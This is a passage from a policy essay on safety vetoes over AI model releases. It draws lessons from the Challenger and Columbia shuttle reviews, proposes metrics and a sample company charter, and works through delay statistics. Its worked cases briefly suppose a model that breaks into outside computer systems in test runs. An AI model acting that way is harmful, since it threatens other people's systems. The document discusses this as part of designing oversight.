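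The government's power to block the model is clearest under MONITOR, because the regulator could refuse approval without showing that an attack was close. Under SAFE, the Secretary could block the model as unacceptably dangerous once the bill's standards were in force. During the first 18 months, however, the government would have only the emergency power, and the company could argue strongly that an attack months away is not a "serious and immediate danger". This is an unfortunate gap in the strongest of the bills, because models with this ability could arrive before the standards take effect.

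In Europe, the Commission could restrict the model if its evaluation supported the concern, since the AI Act doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But it might not finish an evaluation before release. Under the American executive order, officials could use their 30 days to study the model and then ask the company to hold it back, but the company could refuse.

The argument for requiring imminence is that when harm is months away, officials can wait for better evidence and avoid blocking a useful model over a false alarm. Waiting works fairly well for a model that runs only on the company's computers, because the company can add safeguards or cut off access after release. It fails if people can download the model, since nobody can recall the copies, or if the model has already given someone instructions for causing the harm.

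A better test is whether waiting would leave the government without an effective way to prevent the harm. For a downloadable model, the release decision may be the last chance to prevent it, so officials could act on a danger that is still a year away. For a model on the company's own computers, they might first require the company to block questions about dangerous viruses and let the rest of the release go ahead. Such a rule would need the July bill's expiry dates and burden of proof, because officials could also interpret "last chance" too broadly.

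## Detecting a veto that has stopped working

Outsiders tend to judge a safety veto by how often its holder uses it, whether the holder is a company committee or a government official. They can learn little from that count alone, because different causes can produce the same record. If a committee has never blocked a project, every project may have been safe, or engineers may have fixed the problems after early advice. But the members may also be afraid to object, or captured and unwilling to.

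### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose a committee has reviewed 20 projects and vetoed none. A committee that vetoes 14% of projects in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of vetoing none of 20 (0.86 to the 20th power). By the usual 95% standard, this committee's true veto rate could therefore be anything from zero to about 14%. The clinical hold rate for new drugs in 2013, 8.9%, is well inside that range.

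As with the FDA's clinical holds, the meaning of a veto rate depends on how many projects were dangerous. Suppose one project in ten is unsafe, and a good committee catches 80% of the unsafe projects and never blocks a safe one. It has a 19% chance of vetoing nothing in 20 reviews. A captured committee that never objects is certain to veto nothing, so it is about five times as likely to produce that record, which is a reason to worry. If only one project in 50 is unsafe, the good committee has a 72% chance of vetoing nothing, and the absence of vetoes is almost no evidence either way.

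Planted test cases avoid this problem because the person who plants them knows the right answer. A committee that normally catches 80% of dangers would miss two planted ones in a row only 4% of the time, so two misses are stronger evidence of failure than 20 reviews without a veto.

Small tests still give only rough estimates. If a committee catches eight of ten planted cases, its true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If it catches only five of ten the next year, it may have got worse, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of dangers, it would have to catch 29 planted cases in a row. Few committees could review that many full-length test cases in a year, so most will have to combine several kinds of evidence.

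### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal, or O-ring, had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch.

The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). In the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past the first of two seals in a joint and left soot behind it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to close the gap in time. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

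In its report on the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission used testimony to reconstruct what happened next. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so in practice Thiokol had a veto. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the engineers' reading of the data. He objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and said it might delay the shuttle until April.

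Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision without the engineers. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

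Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. Weak data should have counted against launching. NASA's managers did have reason to doubt the data, since gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger. But even if the cold had made no difference, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight.

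Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, but the Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at the urging of his NASA centre, to accommodate a major customer. The officials in charge of the launch never heard about the objection. Counting vetoes would not have revealed it either, because the final paperwork recorded the contractor's approval.

A formal hold had also failed. In July 1985, after seals in another booster joint had eroded badly, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, meaning they should not go ahead until someone dealt with the problem. Mulloy, who imposed the constraint, also had the power to waive it, and did so for six flights in a row. His superiors did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

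### A safety programme that had gone silent

After many hours of testimony on the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the pre-launch conference call, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown. In a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", the commission traced the absence of safety staff to decisions made over several years. At two NASA centres, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they checked. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

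Warnings had also stopped reaching senior managers. In 1983, NASA dropped a rule that made project offices report all flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. The booster office didn't log seal erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports about it. Yet damage to the seals in these joints rose from one of the first nine flights to more than half of the next 16. An official who tracked the number of reported problems would have thought the boosters were getting safer.

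### Columbia and the same mistakes

NASA created a safety office at its headquarters in 1986. But the office had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and the safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. Congress's auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it. In 2002, a task force proposed that an independent safety office should hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

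In January 2003, insulating foam broke off during launch and hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers turned them down. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had again reversed the burden of proof, since the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The safety staff in the key meetings were "largely silent".

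The investigators concluded that NASA's safety veto did not work as NASA had described it. NASA had told them that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", which would be a stronger veto than any other in this field. But programmes bought safety services from their centre's safety office, so an office that objected could annoy its own customer. One official in Houston held four overlapping roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

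The waivers were another warning sign. NASA listed 4,222 failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Many were unavoidable because nobody could redesign or replace the part. But more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. Without an expiry date, a waiver can keep overriding a veto after everyone has forgotten it.

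### The technical authority

The investigators called for an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said investigator Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

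NASA set up the authority in late 2004 under its chief engineer, who gained an independent budget and an active part in approving launches, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). He delegated his powers to "warrant holders", recognised experts who each covered one system, such as the shuttle's engines, or one engineering discipline. NASA paid for their work from a central pool. They ranked equally with programme managers on questions of human safety, and either side could take a dispute to headquarters. NASA also gave its chief safety officer financial independence and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005).

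This arrangement lasted little more than a year. In early 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the ordinary engineering departments of NASA's centres and dropped the word "independent" from its name. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the safety requirements were adequate, the programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety office would confirm the manager's finding. This resembles the three keys proposed in 2002. The change brought the technical authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but also to the people whose work it judged.

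The people who hold technical authority at NASA kept some of their independence. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, archived in 2008, state that their funding comes from outside the project and that disputes can go as high as the administrator. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, they still approve waivers of the requirements they are responsible for, while the programme manager remains responsible for safety.

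In 2005, an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of the investigators' recommendations on management (SpaceRef), but the arrangement was then only months old and Griffin had not yet changed it. Twenty years later, NASA's standing safety panel was less confident. When NASA released the panel's 2025 annual report, it listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel wants the authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure, with consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from NASA's leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will shrink NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960. Such cuts can remove the people who know when to use a veto, even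 if the authority keeps all its formal powers.

The shuttle's later safety record doesn't show whether the reform worked. NASA flew 22 more missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost none. But it had lost two of the first 113, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three even without the reform.

### What nobody has measured about ethics boards

NASA at least had two thorough investigations to learn from, but when an ethics board approves a bad study, the harm may affect a few patients at one hospital, and nobody may connect it with the review. The GAO reported in 2023 that neither federal agency overseeing these boards had assessed how well they protect people.

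The GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services convene experts and other interested parties to examine ways of measuring the boards' effectiveness, and then adopt suitable ones. It also recommended that both agencies assess every year whether they were inspecting enough boards. The department agreed. Congress made the system compulsory in 1974, so these modest proposals show how long a veto can operate without anyone checking its results. A designer should decide what to measure before the first review, because the evidence is very hard to reconstruct later.

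### Measures worth collecting

No single figure can show that a veto works, but several together can show where to look for problems. People can distort any of these figures, sometimes unintentionally.

| Measure | What it may reveal | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Paralysis if long, a careless review if very short | Restarting the clock by calling a file incomplete |
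| Share of holds lifted without any change to the project | Needless holds, or a holder who gives in | Asking for a token change |
| Reasons outside the grounds | Mission creep, or use against a rival | Rewording the reason as a safety concern |
| Informal delays | Vetoes that never enter the record | Making requests by telephone |
| Overrides | A weak holder, or one who often blocks wrongly | Persuading the holder to withdraw first |
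| Amendments to the charter | Gradual loss or growth of the holder's powers | Changing a definition or guidance note instead |
| Departures of reviewers | Fear, or punishment for objecting | Moving critics to other work |
| Planted tests | Missed dangers, or safe cases blocked | Warning the reviewers |
| Later review of approvals and refusals | Wrong decisions in both directions | Choosing which cases to review |

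Time to decision should run from the first submission to the final answer and include cases that are still open. Otherwise the slowest cases drop out of the average, and a committee can improve its figures by leaving them open. Recording whose turn it is to act also helps, so that the committee isn't blamed when a product team takes two months to answer a question.

The share of holds lifted without any change to the project would have exposed the shuttle's problem, because Mulloy waived the constraint on all six flights while the joints still had the same weakness. An overcautious committee that keeps stopping sound projects and then relenting could produce the same figure, so someone has to read a few of the files to tell which is happening.

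Overrides are the easiest measure to misread, because counting them misses objections that were withdrawn. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers withdrew the company's objection themselves, so nobody overruled it. A committee should therefore record each member's view before the discussion and any new evidence that changes it. An objection withdrawn within an hour without new evidence deserves as much scrutiny as a formal override. Members could evade this by keeping their first view vague, so the form should ask for a plain yes or no.

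Changes to definitions need as much attention as amendments to the charter. NASA's safety staff lost sight of the seals partly because of a reporting rule that looked like routine streamlining. An outside auditor could compare the current rules with those of a year earlier and identify which past cases would escape review under each change.

Departures are hard to interpret in a small group. If each of five members has a 15% chance of leaving in any year for ordinary reasons, two or more will leave in about one year out of six. The reasons for leaving matter more than the number of departures, and someone outside the organisation should ask for them, because a member who needs a reference from management may not tell management the truth.

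An auditor needs honest records to detect informal delays and holds issued for reasons outside the permitted grounds, but the veto holder usually keeps those records. To help check them, a short yearly survey could ask product teams whether anyone had asked them to wait without issuing a hold, and what reason they were given. Teams that lost an argument will exaggerate, but if several unconnected teams describe the same unofficial request, the auditor has something specific to investigate.

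### Planted tests and second looks

Planted tests give the most direct evidence, but only if the reviewers can't recognise them. The 2009 undercover test of ethics boards worked because its fake company looked ordinary. One of the three boards gave approval, but a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. A company could run a similar test by taking a real file and removing a safety study or altering a result. Someone outside the committee must know which file it is, so that the planted danger can't reach the public by mistake.

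Some planted cases should be safe projects that look alarming at first. A committee that blocks everything would block every dangerous case, so only the safe ones would reveal its paralysis. The cases should also vary in difficulty, since an organisation that writes its own tests will be tempted to make them easy. Planted cases take up reviewers' time, so a committee with a long backlog may do better with short exercises based on old files, even though its members will know that these are tests.

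Later review of real cases has to include refusals, since a wrongful refusal leaves no accident to investigate. A second panel can judge a random sample of approvals and refusals without seeing the original decisions or anything that happened afterwards. Hiding the outcome matters because a danger looks obvious to anyone who knows that people died.

Disagreement between the panels doesn't prove that the first was wrong. Careful ethics boards have reached opposite conclusions about the same study, and the second panel could share the first one's blind spots. The direction of the disagreements is more useful. If the second panel would have blocked six of 20 approvals and approved none of 20 refusals, the first committee is probably too lenient, at least by its colleagues' standards. Outcomes such as injuries from approved products, or the safety record of a refused product sold in another country,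 can then provide a partial check.

Nobody's pay or promotion should depend on these figures. A committee rewarded for quick decisions will skim proposals, and one expected to issue a few vetoes a year will issue them whether or not the projects are dangerous.

### When publication helps and when it harms

Publication is most useful for totals and final decisions. Outsiders need the number of reviews as well as the number of vetoes. They know that OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, for example, but not how many reviews it conducted, so they cannot calculate a rate. Published reasons let people compare similar cases, and a veto holder who expects that comparison has a motive to be consistent. Overrides and charter amendments should be public for the same reason, without details that would help an attacker.

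Publishing each member's first opinion is riskier. Members who expect their opinions to appear in a newspaper may write a cautious paragraph that fits any outcome, or wait to see what the others think. Staff who report problems have even more to lose. The task force that proposed the three keys in 2002 also warned that some of NASA's arrangements might make it harder for workers to report safety concerns anonymously. Planted tests have to stay secret until they are over.

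However, secrecy also protects members who never object, because outsiders who can't see the votes can't tell a captured member from a brave one. A reasonable compromise is to give an outside auditor the full record immediately and to publish members' votes, without staff names, after a fixed delay, perhaps a year. By then the commercial pressure over that product will have eased.

Confidentiality should never keep an objection from the person who makes the final decision. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known that Thiokol's engineers opposed it almost unanimously. He had heard only that some people at the company had raised a concern and that it was settled. The recommendation sent up the chain of command that night should have included the engineers' dissent in their own words and a count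 of how many of them shared it, even if none of it was made public.

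## A worked charter for a company safety veto

The shuttle's launch constraint failed partly because the manager who imposed it could also waive it without telling his superiors. A company can close gaps like that by writing a charter before the first dispute, when nobody knows which side a rule will favour.

The charter below is one defensible design among several for an AI company that makes eight major release decisions a year. It covers only the power to stop a release, whereas METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template for a developer's whole safety policy. The committee has five members: two safety engineers from the company and three people from outside. A separate trust appoints and pays them. The company chooses the first trustees, who then choose their own successors.

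> 1. The committee may stop a model's public release, or its use across the company, only to prevent death, serious injury, unauthorised entry into a computer system, or an equally serious harm that it describes in writing.
> 2. The committee may not weigh revenue, launch dates, competitors' plans or the company's reputation.
> 3. The product team must run tests that the committee chose in advance and show that the model causes such harm in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. Any employee may send the committee evidence directly.
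> 4. The committee has 14 days from receiving the results. If no member acts, the release may go ahead. The clock stops while fewer than four people can vote.
> 5. Any one member may pause a release for up to ten days by naming a danger and a test that can finish in that time. The trust may lift a pause if the stated reason is outside the grounds. A second pause needs new evidence.
> 6. When the pause ends, the release goes ahead unless three members vote to hold it. A hold lasts 30 days and states what would end it. Three members may renew it if the product team has not met those conditions. Two reserves stand in for absent members and fill empty seats.
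> 7. A hold covers only the users, uses or abilities that create the danger, unless the committee explains why a partial hold would not work.
> 8. Two-thirds of the company's directors may override a hold on one model. They must first send the trust their reasons and the committee's objections, then wait five days.
> 9. Members serve a single five-year term, and one term ends each year. The trust pays them a flat fee from money that the company deposits three years ahead. It may remove a member only for hiding a conflict of interest or neglecting the work.
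> 10. Changes to this charter need the consent of the directors and the trust, and do not apply to a model already under review.
> 11. Each year an auditor chosen by the trust reviews the committee's decisions, plants two test files and publishes the totals.

### What each choice costs

The grounds and the excluded considerations follow the clause drafted earlier. The best alternative is a broader ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six possible jobs for one, including advising directors on research priorities and commercial partnerships. Such a board could object to slow harms that this committee would probably have to let pass. But almost any business decision could then become a safety dispute, and directors would be less willing to let the board's decisions bind them. Under this charter, the directors weigh a model's public benefits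 if they consider an override.

About 3,000 clean runs would meet the product team's burden of proof. A full safety case might cover dangers that no fixed test detects, but a committee that demanded one instead could always find it incomplete. OpenAI still treats safety cases as a goal, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability, which makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation.

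If nobody acts within 14 days, the release goes ahead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a stricter default for models that only the company's own staff use. A staff team would test the model and report to a board of independent experts, who would have to approve it before anyone used it. Requiring approval is better if an accident could be catastrophic, but a slow committee could then stop a release without giving a reason. Under this charter, one worried member can prevent a release from going ahead by default. The 14-day clock stops while the committee is short of members, because an empty committee would never object.

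A hold needs three votes, however many members attend. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, uses a majority of those present. That is easier to reach, but here it would let two members hold a release if only three attended. With a fixed number, absences favour release. If the pause gives each member a 90% chance of recognising a real danger, five members confirm 99% of dangers, but three who must all agree confirm only 73%. The reserves are there to fill in for absent members. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board which can meet only at the company's request can't respond to an emergency, so the vote here happens automatically.

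Stopping the whole release every time would be simpler to enforce than a partial hold, but it would delay users who were never at risk. A partial hold works badly if the company plans to let people download the model, because those people can remove its restrictions.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors might need the same voting majority for an override as the ethics board. That would be 60% here, slightly less than two-thirds. Allowing no override would resist pressure better but would leave wrongful holds uncorrected. The directors could also send their reasons to someone other than the trust. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. That body would probably have more technical knowledge than the trust, but competitors would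 help run it.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, also recommend staggered terms, removal only for cause and funding that the company can't take back. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending terms close to their own. But Schuett and colleagues, who don't sit on it, agree that nobody should be able to remove a member over a substantive decision. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that affected communities lead bodies that can veto research, with public meetings and possibly elected members. Outsiders might accept a veto from such a body more readily, but a public hearing on how a model breaks into computers would help attackers. The two employees are on this committee because, as Lawfare argued, independent oversight has proved ineffective when it exists only at board level.

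Members need proper pay because the work is substantial. If each file takes five working days and each pause takes five more, a member will spend about 58 days a year on the committee, or more than a day a week. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two meetings. Meta's board has a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta pays into a trust several years ahead.

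The main alternative to the yearly review is a permanent audit team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team that reports to the directors and can attend meetings and interview staff to check whether managers follow safety policy in practice. It would know the company better than a yearly reviewer, but Schuett concedes that senior management can capture it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also find that audits of governance, such as who can override whom, go out of date more slowly than audits of models. A yearly review is therefore often enough for the committee's procedures, but not for the models.

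The trust chooses the auditor because a developer that picks its own has a conflict of interest, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues. That article prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own money on the assessment. An auditor could also work inside the company for longer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot from November 2026 with four outside groups, under rules for disputes and conflicts of interest.

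### How much delay to expect

The earlier voting figures give a rough estimate. If 5% of releases are dangerous, 7.6 of the eight are safe in an average year. If each member independently objects to 10% of safe releases, the number of safe releases paused each year is

7.6 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 3.1.

At ten days each, the pauses add up to about 31 days, or four days per safe release. If members make mistakes at the same rate in the second vote, the committee will wrongly hold a safe release less than once in 35 years. It will miss a dangerous one about once in 130 years if the pause produces good evidence, but about once in eight years if it produces none. These errors will be more frequent if members rely on one another's reading.

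Eight decisions a year is a high estimate. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or just over three releases a year. At that rate, the pauses would total about 13 days a year. The table assumes eight releases and varies the other two assumptions.

| Safe releases each member objects to | Safe releases paused per year | Total delay, 5-day pause | Total delay, 10-day pause | Total delay, 30-day pause |
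|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 9 days | 17 days | 52 days |
| 10% | 3.1 | 16 days | 31 days | 93 days |
| 20% | 5.1 | 26 days | 51 days | 153 days |
| 30% | 6.3 | 32 days | 63 days | 190 days |

Eight releases a year come about 46 days apart. After a 14-day review and a ten-day pause, the committee has three weeks before the next file arrives. After a 30-day pause it has two days, so any further delay runs into the next release. The design becomes unworkable when pauses reach about 30 days, or at shorter pauses if members object freely. With 30-day pauses and a 20% error rate, five safe releases a year would each be a month late, and managers would start calling releases minor updates to avoid the committee.

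The ordinary review could cause more delay than the pauses. If the product team sends its results only when everything else is ready, eight 14-day reviews add 112 days a year. The team can avoid this delay by sending the results two weeks before each planned launch.

Whether one member should be able to pause a release depends on how much a ten-day pause costs. Requiring two members would cut the number of safe releases paused from 3.1 a year to 0.6, but the committee would catch 91% of dangers instead of 98%. If an accident costs $1 billion, as in the earlier examples, the one-member rule is better as long as a pause costs less than about $12 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that expects a release to increase it by a tenth could lose up to $55 million from a ten-day pause. It should require two members unless it thinks an accident would cost more than about $4.6 billion,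 which is quite possible for the most capable models.

### Three releases

In the first case, the evidence of danger is clear. A model breaks into an outside computer system in 12 of 3,000 test runs. If its true rate were one in 1,000, the highest allowed, the chance of 12 or more break-ins would be below one in 10,000. A member pauses the release and asks for the same tests without internet access. The break-ins stop, and the committee votes for a partial hold, which lets the company release a version that only answers questions. The company must hold back the version that can act on the internet until the product team fixes it. The directors could override the hold, but they would have to explain to the trust why 12 break-ins were acceptable.

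In the second case, the evidence is ambiguous and a competitor plans to launch in a week. The model has committed two harmful acts in 3,000 runs. That is below the limit, but a model exactly at the limit would commit two or fewer 42% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the product team needs about 3,300 more runs without a harmful act. A committee member names that test and pauses the release. The competitor launches first, and the committee has to ignore that launch.

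If the new runs are all clean, the release goes ahead about ten days late. But even if the model's true rate is half the limit, the chance of 3,300 clean runs is only 19%. If they aren't all clean, the committee has to choose between accepting weaker proof and holding a model that is probably within the limit, so in close cases wrongful holds will be more common than the estimate above implies. If the directors consider an override, they may take the competitor's launch into account, but they should have to show that the competitor's model has the same abilities.

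The third case is an objection that is really about reputation. A member dislikes a model that writes crude jokes about politicians and fears bad headlines. If the member says so, the trust lifts the pause, because reputation is not a permitted reason. A shrewder member writes that the jokes could provoke violence. The trust can't reject that objection, because violence is a permitted reason, so the member has to name a test. If the test finds nothing that would plausibly lead to an attack, the other members vote to release the model after a ten-day delay.

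The charter does much worse if three members share the worry about headlines. They can impose a 30-day hold by citing a safety reason that none of them believes. The directors can override it, and the auditor can later ask what evidence supported it, but neither will recover the lost month. Management can still withhold an embarrassing model on its own authority.

### When the directors can undo it

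The charter is weakest against the company's own directors. If they adopt it as an ordinary company policy, without the trust, they can rewrite it or replace the committee at their next meeting. Many companies would start from this position. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of 12 AI companies, and chief executives mostly kept wide discretion over releases. The deadlines and written reasons would still help such a company, but the committee would not be independent.

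A contract with a separate trust is stronger, though Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of breaking it is having to pay. A $50 million penalty would not deter directors who expect to earn $55 million by launching ten days earlier. The company can also avoid the committee by not consulting it. Axon announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools without asking its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

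People with full formal authority can still be forced to back down. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Under this charter the directors can't dismiss a committee member, but the trustees could give way to the same kind of pressure.

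Rewriting the text attracts less attention than replacing people. Just Security wrote that Anthropic "quietly gutted" its promise to pause when it revised its policy in February 2026. This charter would have required the trust's consent to such a change. But trustees may well consent if they hear that the company will collapse unless it can match its competitors. Publishing the contract would help outsiders notice such changes. Yoshino and Lemos complain that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust is not public, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override it.

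Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. A charter that only the company and its trust can enforce might fail that test. The best remedy is to give someone outside both, such as a state attorney general, the right to enforce it, as in California's agreement with OpenAI. The company would then find it harder to correct a bad clause and would have to trust a public official not to use the agreement for political ends.
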